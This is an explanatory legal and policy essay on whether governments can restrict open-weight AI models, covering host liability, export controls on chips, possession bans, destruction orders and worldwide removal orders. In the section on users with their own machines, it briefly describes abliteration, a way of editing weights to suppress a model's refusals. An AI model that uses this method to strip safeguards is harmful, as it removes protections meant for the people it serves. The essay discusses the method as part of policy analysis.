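The hospital could reply that the weights are a defective product, not information. Some courts have let product liability claims proceed against online services, but mostly over features the service designed itself, and Hugging Face did not design the model.

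A cloud company that runs the model for its customers is more exposed to liability. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information that it helped to create, and the cloud company's own machines compute each answer. The company would argue that the developer's weights determine the content of each answer. Courts have not settled whether running a model counts as helping to create its answers.

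Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, which is why copyright notices are the quickest way to get a file removed from an American site. Meta sent one in March 2023, after somebody leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the code-sharing site GitHub took down a tool for downloading them. This works only if the developer owns a copyright in its weights, which is doubtful in American law because a machine produces them. It also doesn't help when the developer wants people to have the file.

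Axios reported that the executive order officials dropped in 2025 would have made American hosts of Chinese models accept liability for security breaches. A President cannot repeal Section 230 by executive order or give the hospital a new right to sue, so such an order would have to rest on powers Congress has already granted. The easiest to use would be the purchasing power, since the government could refuse to buy cloud services from a company that hosts Chinese models without guaranteeing their security. The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules, which it used against Kaspersky, also let it approve a transaction with conditions. It could try to require testing and a security guarantee for hosting K3, but this would face the same doubt about informational materials as a ban.

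No host could honestly give the guarantee, because nobody can reliably find hidden functions in weights. Most American companies would presumably stop offering the models. Businesses that use K3 through an American cloud company would then lose a convenient and fairly private service, but anyone able to run the model could still download it from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site in China.

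### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face has removed models without being ordered to. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan. He had further trained GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from a notoriously racist section of the forum 4chan. He had also let the model post thousands of messages there as if it were a person.

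Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Adelaide, objected on the model's page that anyone could use it. Other researchers complained too. Within days of the upload, Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads.

A copy of the model remained on the Internet Archive. Anyone who missed it could have repeated Kilcher's training at modest cost, because GPT-J was still on Hugging Face and the collection of 4chan posts was still on a public research site. To suppress the model, a regulator would have had to find every copy and also remove GPT-J and the collection of posts, both of which had legitimate uses.

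### App stores and payment firms

Most phone users depend on one of two app stores. On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the DSA. Kamp considered the app illegal because it sent Germans' personal data to China without adequate protection. DeepSeek had not complied with an earlier request to withdraw the app. Apple and Google then had to examine the claim and decide what to do, but they did not have to agree with it.

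An app store acts faster when it faces penalties itself. The American law on TikTok set penalties of $5,000 per user for companies that kept distributing the app. Apple and Google removed it on 18 January 2025, the day before the law took effect, and restored it in February only after the Attorney General had assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. A similar measure would work against Moonshot's chatbot but would have almost no effect on K3's weights, which people get from websites.

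Payment firms have even less to do with a free download, but they matter to the sites that offer it because most of those sites also sell something. In May 2025 Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies, and removed thousands of them. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

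The First Amendment limits how American officials may press payment companies and other intermediaries to stop serving a website. In 2015 a sheriff near Chicago wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex, and both did so. A federal appeals court held that he had violated the First Amendment by threatening the companies in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a New York regulator's pressure on insurers. An official may still try to persuade a bank, or enforce a law against it. If courts decide that model weights are not speech, the First Amendment would give much less protection to a site that offers them for download.

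### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

Many users of the largest open-weight models rent computing power because these models need far more than an ordinary office has. Developers need even more to train the next model. Commerce's rule of 19 November 2026 makes use of this dependence on computing power.

Earlier rules required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips were sent elsewhere. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a Chinese-owned cloud company operating abroad. According to Greenberg Traurig, Commerce issued guidance in June 2026 telling exporters to check who ultimately owned their customers. But a Chinese developer could avoid the restriction by renting the same chips from a Japanese or Malaysian company.

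The new section 744.24 of the export regulations closes much of that gap by making the licence requirement depend on the data centre's customers. Nvidia, for example, needs a licence to sell chips to a Japanese company for a data centre in Osaka if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in the listed countries or owned from there. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

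(Readers who look up the rule will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "Artificial Intelligence". An executive order changed the government's term.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Commerce calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or about 330 of the newer and faster B200s.

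Commerce counts an operator's data centres together if the operator has networked them to share work and data as one facility. The rule also applies to covered American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

The obligation can arise long after the sale. If the operator in Osaka starts with Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing, the operator itself needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Operators that were already providing such services before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies in February may miss the deadline, because the licence has to be granted by then.

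The Commerce Department exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. The exemption spares ordinary Chinese internet businesses, but it will be hard to enforce because the same chips can be used to rank videos and to train language models.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them. Commerce also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

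### Why the rule controls chips and not connections

Commerce chose to regulate chips partly because of its own past opinions on cloud computing. Requiring a licence each time a developer in Beijing connected to computers in Osaka would have contradicted those opinions and reopened the dispute, also raised by the June order against Anthropic, over whether remote use is an export.

A chip shipped abroad from California is plainly an export. Most advanced chips ship from Taiwan, but American rules also cover foreign-made chips if companies used American technology to design or make them. The Commerce Department can therefore require a licence for these shipments and make the outcome depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's customers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows the earlier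 position on cloud computing without explicitly overturning it.

This reasoning is weakest for chips that have already arrived. The export regulations treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so Commerce can argue that the operator in Osaka makes a transfer when it takes on the Beijing developer as a customer. The operator could answer that it still holds the chips in the same place and uses them as before. If an operator served Chinese customers before the rule and continues to do so, there is not even a change of use. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's statements about such earlier arrangements "contestable".

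But the operator in Osaka will need new chips in a few years. By threatening to withhold them, the United States may be able to make it comply without sending an official into the building, regardless of who has the better legal argument.

The table applies the data-centre rule to five buyers of new H100s whose plans the seller knows. It assumes that each data centre has no other customers from the listed countries.

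| Planned use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing developer rents 1,000 chips in Osaka to train a model | Yes | The computing power exceeds the threshold |
| Beijing developer rents 500 chips in Osaka | No | About 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| Beijing retailer uses 1,000 chips in Osaka for product recommendations | No | Commerce exempted recommender systems |
| Indonesian bank runs Kimi K3 on 1,000 chips in Osaka | No | The bank is not based in a listed country or owned from one |
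| Beijing developer rents 1,000 chips in Virginia | Apparently not | A sale within the United States is not an export |

The rule in the last row restricts exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese developer may find it easier to rent American chips in Virginia than in Osaka. American officials can inspect the Virginia data centre and question its managers, but Commerce would probably need the Remote Access Security Act or another new power to restrict the rental itself.

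### What does the threshold allow?

The threshold suits a rule about training. Chips totalling 12 million TPP can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. Even at that speed, which no real data centre sustains, training the Hangzhou developer's model, which requires 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would take more than twelve years. A Chinese company that wants to train such a model abroad in a few months therefore needs many times the permitted computing power.

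Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If a company stores each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of 18 H100s. The 758 chips that a Chinese company could rent without crossing the threshold could hold about 40 copies, or somewhat fewer once they also hold users' conversations. The copies do not need to communicate, so the company could run more of them in other, unconnected data centres.

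The bank in the table is more important for open weights. Commerce's test depends on where the customer comes from, and the bank may run any model. A rule based on the model would require every cloud company to find out what its customers compute. Many customers would resent that, and some could hide what they were computing.

The chip rule therefore affects open-weight models mainly by slowing the developers that would release the next ones. Just Security accepts that export controls may delay progress this way, but doubts they can succeed against innovation spread around the world through open releases and adaptation. American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips directly to China by replacing a presumption of denial with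 case-by-case review.

Khawam's argument holds up well for chips if the aim is to delay a future model. It gives much less reason to expect export rules to control a model that is already public. At most, they can make large-scale use of that model more expensive for particular customers.

### Users with their own machines

Someone who already has the weights and a suitable computer needs none of these intermediaries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A K3 user, for example, needs 18 H100s and so has to buy expensive servers or find a cloud company. Small models can run on a laptop, and developers keep improving them.

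Developers also advertise this independence. The day after the June order against Anthropic, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, according to the online magazine Lawfare. The offer was well timed because many customers had just lost access to Fable 5 without warning.

Companies that fine-tune models for customers are easier to reach than individuals who modify models on their own computers. A government could require these companies to identify their customers and to refuse to remove safeguards. Such a rule would stop people who lack the skill to remove safeguards themselves, but the skill needed is modest. In a method called abliteration, a user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it, without a new training run. Transformer's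 *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of "uncensored" and "abliterated" models are already on Hugging Face, so most people can download one instead of making their own.

Mishcon de Reya (2026) reaches a similar judgement about Anthropic's July proposals, which included tighter chip controls and mandatory testing of powerful models. The law firm takes Anthropic's concerns about hacking seriously but expects sophisticated actors to obtain hacking abilities anyway.

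### Proving where a modified model came from

An order to remove "Kimi K3" from every American download site would be easy to apply to exact copies. A site can calculate a hash, or short fingerprint, for each file and compare it with the hashes of the banned files. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely, so anyone who compresses K3, fine-tunes it or just saves it in another format produces a file that the check will miss.

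Investigators who have both models' weights can look for deeper similarities. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its original than two separately trained models would be to each other. It is debatable how close the weights must be to show that one model was built on the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and reported a correlation of 0.927 in one statistical pattern of the weights. The group concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen. Huawei denied it, and the public had no agreed standard for deciding who was right.

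Sometimes a model's behaviour gives better evidence. In 2024 students at Stanford released Llama 3-V, which they presented as their own work. The Chinese company ModelBest showed that Llama 3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo strips that ModelBest's staff had scanned and labelled but never published. ModelBest's own model could also read them, and it made many of the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama 3-V.

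Distillation is harder to prove because the new model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so comparing files shows little. The best evidence is probably in the records of the company whose model was copied, such as logs of thousands of accounts being used to ask systematic questions. Those records can show that somebody collected the answers, but not which model they trained on them.

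A company that offers a modified model only as an online service can keep the weights from investigators, but a regulator with jurisdiction over the company and the right statute can demand the files and training records. This would matter for the Senate's proposed Pentagon ban, which covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones. The Pentagon could require an American supplier to document its model's origins as a condition of the contract, and the supplier could be punished for lying. An anonymous uploader who renames a fine-tuned copy of K3 has signed no contract, and the download site would have to investigate the file or leave it up.

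## Can a regulator act against copies already held inside the country?

Suppose a wealthy hobbyist in Ohio has downloaded Kimi K3 and runs it on his own servers. He and his machines are on American territory, so international law allows the United States to forbid him to run or keep the model, or to make him delete it. Officials would still need a statute that applies to private holders, and few statutes do. Even when the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, it let existing customers keep using the software without penalty.

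### Forbidding a use

Most AI law applies to businesses. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10), in the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX (2024), also exempts individuals from deployers' duties if their activity is "purely" personal. A retired teacher in Lyon can therefore use a model he runs at home to make a joke deepfake video of his brother without having to label it.

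The Act does not define a purely personal activity. A court might look to European privacy law, which has a similar exclusion for household activities. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a Czech homeowner's use of a security camera was not purely a household activity because the camera also filmed the public street. By the same reasoning, the teacher could lose the exclusion if he used a model to identify people walking past his window. He could answer that *Recital 13* of the Act's preamble (DATUREX, 2024) recognises that a system may affect people other than its deployer and keeps the exclusion anyway.

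If the teacher started selling translations, he would become a deployer, but his duties would still be light. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Criminal law reaches private users more directly. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought a new British offence into force on 6 February 2026. It covers anyone who creates a fake intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, or asks somebody else to create one. It applies to a person alone at home, whatever model they use. Because the offence does not depend on a definition of an AI model, users cannot avoid it by fine-tuning the model or renaming the file.

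But police can usually act on such an offence only once they learn that somebody has made the image. The main argument for banning possession is that officials would want to act earlier if a model could help its user shut down a power station.

### The British offence of possessing an image generator

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of a possession ban for an AI tool. The section makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the ban covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

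The accused has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. The section does not expressly require prosecutors to prove that the holder knew. The accused also has a defence if somebody sent them the tool unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence services, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people who investigate crime. A hosting company commits no offence if it did not know what a user had stored and, once it found out, promptly removed the file.

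The offence covers only tools "made or adapted" to produce illegal images, so an ordinary image model remains legal even though a criminal could misuse it. Many of the worst tools are small add-on files that change what an ordinary model draws, and the section would cover the add-on without banning the model. A model fine-tuned for adult pornography that also produces abuse images easily would be a harder case, because prosecutors would have to show what its maker adapted it to do.

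Parliament made it an offence to possess tools for making child abuse images, but not to possess tools for making fake intimate images of adults, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Childrens Wellbeing and Schools Act*.

The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April and that some provisions took effect on 29 June. Section 72 was not among them. It takes effect only when the government sets a date, and the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as prospective on 25 August.

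### Could a legislature ban possession of a general-purpose model?

The British wording would not cover K3, because Moonshot made the model for ordinary tasks, so a legislature would have to define the banned model differently. If it banned K3 by name, holders would know which model was banned, but they could argue that a modified version was a different model. A limit on training computation would avoid that argument, but a holder cannot read that figure from the file. A ban based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose best, but hardly any private holder could test whether a model can break into a power station's network.

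American courts would be reluctant to imprison someone who did not know that his copy had the features that made it illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police had found an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. The owner said it had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal, since many Americans own guns innocently and Congress had not clearly removed the need for such proof. Courts would probably read a federal ban on model weights the same way unless Congress expressly ruled that out.

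The US Constitution also limits possession bans. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and a Georgia court convicted him of possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may not tell a man in his own house "what books he may read or what films he may watch". States could still ban the sale of such films. The Court added in a footnote that governments could still make it a crime to possess drugs, guns or stolen goods.

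In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the US Supreme Court let Ohio criminalise the private possession of child pornography. Ohio was trying to protect children by shrinking the market for the images and encouraging people who had them to destroy them. The Court had earlier ruled, in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), that Georgia could not criminalise the private possession of obscene material to protect the viewer's own mind.

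If courts decided that weights are not speech, K3 would be closer to the guns in the *Stanley* footnote, and Congress could probably ban it. If they decided that weights are speech, the government could still cite *Osborne* and argue that it wanted to prevent cyberattacks, not to control what the hobbyist reads. But the images in *Osborne* recorded the abuse of real children, whereas most of what people do with K3 is lawful. Ohio could also hope to reduce demand for the images, while taking K3 away from Americans would not stop an attacker in another country from downloading it. If Congress banned a model because of the political opinions in its answers, *Stanley* would be a strong defence.

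A federal judge in Wisconsin has already applied *Stanley* to AI-generated images. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using the image model Stable Diffusion to generate obscene pictures of children who did not exist. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures, because *Stanley* protects a person's right to keep obscene material at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them continue. The government appealed. In Britain, possessing such pictures is a crime, and possessing a tool made to generate them will also be a crime once section 72 takes effect.

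### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, would ban possession of far more than a tool for one crime. Their earlier summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states only that nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

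The bill also covers possession, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

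On a literal reading, the hobbyist in Ohio would be breaking this law. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and K3 is close to the best of them. He uses K3 only to plan holidays, but that would not help him, because the bill's test is what a system can do. Someone who had downloaded K3 but never run it could argue that a file on a disk is not yet a "system" and shows no traits. The government would answer that "deploy" already covers running a model, even internally, so "possess" must cover more than that.

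Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of its temporary pause on development, which would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill's separate ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, depends on what a system can do.

A violation could bring up to twenty years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover both intentional and reckless violations. In criminal law, a person is normally reckless if he knows of a serious risk and ignores it. An engineer who follows AI news closely might struggle to deny that he knew what K3 could do, while someone who had kept a small, old model for sorting recipes would face little risk.

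Congress has not passed the bill. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the Congress that meets in January 2027, aimed at recursive self-improvement (AI that designs better AI). If that bill omitted the word "possess", it would probably not affect people who merely hold weights.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (July 2026), applies only to companies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The companies would have to build the technical means to do so, but these would not work on the hobbyist's copy of K3.

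### Orders to destroy a model

American officials have made companies destroy models before. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, settled with the photo-storage company Everalbum. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its face recognition feature and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

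In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled government allegations that it had collected data without parents' permission through a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms it had built with the data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled in December 2023 after its face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the photos and the models developed from them, and could not use face recognition for security in its shops for five years.

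Each of these orders followed an allegation that a particular company had broken the law. The companies all agreed to the orders, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC can force an unwilling company to destroy a model. The orders were also practical because the companies controlled the systems that held the models.

If Everalbum had published its model before the settlement, the FTC's order would not have bound the people who downloaded it. The order against Rite Aid required it to tell other companies that had received its photos or models to delete them, but a company that ignored the request would not have violated the order. A recall under the EU's AI Act has the same limit. The hobbyist who runs K3 in his garage is not running a business, and the FTC could make him delete the model only by showing that he had engaged in an unfair or deceptive business practice.

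### Copies older than the ban

The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal when it occurred. Under a law passed in 2027, prosecutors could not charge the hobbyist with having K3 in 2026, but they could charge him with keeping it after the law took effect, because that would be new conduct. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule.

A fair law would give holders time to comply. In December 2018, the US federal firearms agency gave owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. It claimed that an old ban on machine guns already covered them. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) and struck down the rule. Many owners had presumably destroyed their bump stocks by then. An agency that reinterpreted an old statute to ban private copies of a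 model would also risk having its rule struck down after people had complied.

The hobbyist might also ask for compensation, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts are reluctant to apply this requirement to bans on dangerous objects. When Maryland outlawed bump stocks and similar devices, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the state owed the owners nothing because it had not taken the devices for itself or for anyone else.

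Even if the hobbyist won, he would probably get very little compensation, because it normally depends on market value and anyone can download K3 for free. He would also keep his servers, which can run other models. A company that had spent a million dollars adapting K3 to its own work would have lost something valuable, so its claim would be more serious.

### Searching for an offline model

A ban on possession would also make it easier for police to get a search warrant. An American judge can issue one if there is probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. As long as it is legal to keep K3, the presence of the file is not evidence of a crime. If Congress banned possession, a neighbour's report of servers in a garage might be enough for a warrant.

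Police could not get a warrant for every house with a powerful computer, because the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the place and the things to be seized. Businesses have less protection. Inspectors may enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. A statute could authorise routine inspections of other businesses, including data centres, if owners could take objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

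Officials would also need some reason to suspect a particular person. The most useful lead may be a download record, since a site such as Hugging Face may have kept the account name or internet address of whoever downloaded the model. That record would not show whether the person still had the model, and it would not include anyone who copied it from a friend's disk.

If the machine is offline, what else there is to notice depends on the size of the model.

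| Clue | K3 on 18 H100 chips | Model with 8 billion parameters on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Specialist servers worth several hundred thousand dollars | An ordinary laptop |
| Power at full load | About 13 kilowatts for the chips alone | Usually under 0.1 kilowatts |
| File size, at four bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | About 4 gigabytes, much like a film |

Electricity records could help to confirm a suspicion but would prove little by themselves. Thirteen kilowatts is about ten times what an average American home uses, but a fast charger for an electric car can draw nearly as much, and the same servers could be running a legal model.

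American courts have limited this kind of monitoring. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and needed a warrant. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city also carried out a search when its smart meters recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what people did at home. The court allowed the metering because the city was running a utility rather than looking for crimes, a justification that would not apply to a programme to find banned models.

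Police who seize a machine can find the weights and perhaps a history of what the owner asked, but if the disk is encrypted, they need the password. American state courts disagree about whether a suspect has to reveal it. The highest court in Massachusetts has allowed judges to order this when prosecutors can prove that the suspect knows the password, while Pennsylvania's has held that such an order violates the right against self-incrimination. British law is stricter and punishes refusal of a lawful demand with up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases of national security or child indecency. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a further power for customs officers to require travellers to unlock a device at the border if the officers reasonably suspect that it contains child sexual abuse material.

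Deletion is harder to confirm than possession. A hobbyist can show an inspector an empty disk, but he cannot prove that he has no other copy. The inspector would have to rely on a sworn statement and the threat of prosecution for lying.

To find small models on ordinary laptops, a government would need something like scanning software on everyone's devices. In 2021 Apple proposed a narrower version, which would check photos for known child abuse images before people uploaded them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Apple's software would have recognised a known picture after small edits, but a scanner for model weights would miss many modified models and could not check unplugged disks.

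Bans on private possession work better when the authorities already know who the holders are. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, owners handed in more than 160,000 in return for compensation. Police knew whom to ask because every legal owner had needed a certificate. A government would have no similar record of who holds K3, because nobody needed a certificate to download it, but it could make download sites record who takes a copy of the next powerful model.

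## What can a government do about copies and people abroad?

Governments often have good grounds for making rules about foreign conduct, but they usually have to enforce those rules at home, against whatever the foreigner owns or wants there. Britain could collect handguns because their owners lived in Britain, but British police cannot delete a model that British law forbids from a server in Oregon without American consent, even if somebody has used it to harm people in Britain.

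A government's most ambitious option is to order a company with a local office to remove something worldwide. Courts have considered such orders for search results and social media posts, but apparently not yet for model weights.

### Worldwide orders against Google and Facebook

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, sued a distributor, Datalink, for selling a networking device that Equustek said was a copy of its own. Datalink ignored the court's orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location, as *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google* recounts. Equustek then asked the court for an order against Google, which had no part in the dispute. Google had agreed to remove certain pages from google.ca, but buyers could still find Datalink through Google's other sites. The judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

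In June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order 7–2. According to Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect*, the majority held that a court with jurisdiction over a company can control its conduct anywhere if the order would not work otherwise. Google could make the change easily, and had to act only where it controlled the search engine. The majority also doubted that the order threatened free expression, since Datalink's websites broke several court orders. Torys' *SCC Upholds Worldwide Ban on Certain Search Results* (2017) quotes the majority's view that preventing irreparable harm "far outweighed" any such concern.

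Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that Section 230 protected Google and that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. Google then asked the Canadian court to lift the order. The judge refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not oblige Google to show Datalink's websites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. Google also had business in Canada that it could lose by disobeying.

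European law leaves more to each country. In 2016 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for removing certain search results about individuals from its European sites only. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google v. CNIL* (2019) that EU law required removal throughout the Union, but not worldwide. It also required measures that at least seriously discouraged people in the Union from finding the links through Google's other sites. A national authority could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the fine because no French statute gave the CNIL power to order worldwide removal and the CNIL had not weighed the two interests.

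Nine days after its ruling on Google, the Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf", among other things. The Court held that the EU's directive on online services did not prevent an Austrian judge from ordering the worldwide removal of the post and others with equivalent content, if the order respected international law. The Court did not explain what international law allowed. Austria's Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 2020.

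### The stabbing video on X

Australia's case shows how much can depend on a statute's wording. On 15 April 2024 a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney. The next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. X blocked the posts for users in Australia and left them up for everyone else.

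People in Australia could still see the video by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The Commissioner therefore wanted X to hide the posts from everyone, and obtained a temporary order requiring this on 22 April. On 13 May, Kennett (2024) refused to extend the order in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*.

The Online Safety Act treats material as removed once no user in Australia can reach it. This definition helped the Commissioner, because some Australians could still reach the posts, but it also suggested that Parliament had been thinking of Australian users. Capital Brief's *Judge says eSafety failed to establish global removal of stabbing video* reports that Justice Kennett had no doubt it would be reasonable for X to delete the posts. However, he thought the Act probably did not require X to do so. If it did, an Australian official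 would be deciding what people in every other country could watch, which he found hard to reconcile with the comity of nations, the respect that states owe one another's laws. The Conversation's *eSafety commissioner drops court effort* reports that he also expected other countries to ignore or disparage such an order. He was concerned that an unenforceable injunction could bring the courts into disrepute.

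The ruling concerned a temporary order, and no final order followed. The Commissioner dropped the court case in June 2024. The parties later settled related tribunal proceedings, and the Commissioner explained in the *eSafety statement* that it preferred to wait for a review of the Act.

### Would a court order the removal of weights everywhere?

Suppose French officials discover that an open-weight model newly uploaded to Hugging Face can break into the control systems of power stations. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so a French court can give it orders. The officials ask the court to order Hugging Face to delete the weights worldwide.

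The court would first look for a statute that allows this, as the CNIL's defeat shows. The AI Act would probably not be enough, because its powers to restrict and withdraw models concern the Union's market, which does not include a download in Brazil.

If France had a suitable statute, its argument would be stronger than the Australian one. The stabbing video harmed people who watched it, so blocking it in Australia protected most Australians. Blocking the weights in France would not protect French power stations, because an attacker could download the weights in Brazil. In this respect the case is closer to *Equustek*, where Datalink could still have sold abroad if Google had removed it only from google.ca.

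But Datalink was openly defying a court, and few governments would have defended its sales. The power-station model may be legal in Brazil, and a French judge could be taking it away from a hospital there that uses it to read scans. This objection would be much weaker for a model built to make child abuse images, because most countries would want that model off the site.

The judge would also have to ask what the order would achieve. Most buyers found Datalink through Google, so removing it from Google's results hurt its business, but someone who wants to attack a power station will look for the weights on ModelScope or a file-sharing network. An order given within an hour of the upload, before others have made copies, might prevent a good deal of harm, but a month later it would mostly inconvenience law-abiding users.

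As in Google's case, an American court might refuse to enforce the French order. But American law would not necessarily stop Hugging Face from complying, since Section 230 does not require a website to keep a file.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

It is much harder to enforce the law against a company with no local office. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of face images from the internet into a database that police and security agencies can search. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order to stop and delete the data. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of this. It has argued that it has neither offices nor customers in the EU and that European privacy law does not apply to it.

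Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the company appealed. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, mainly because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision.

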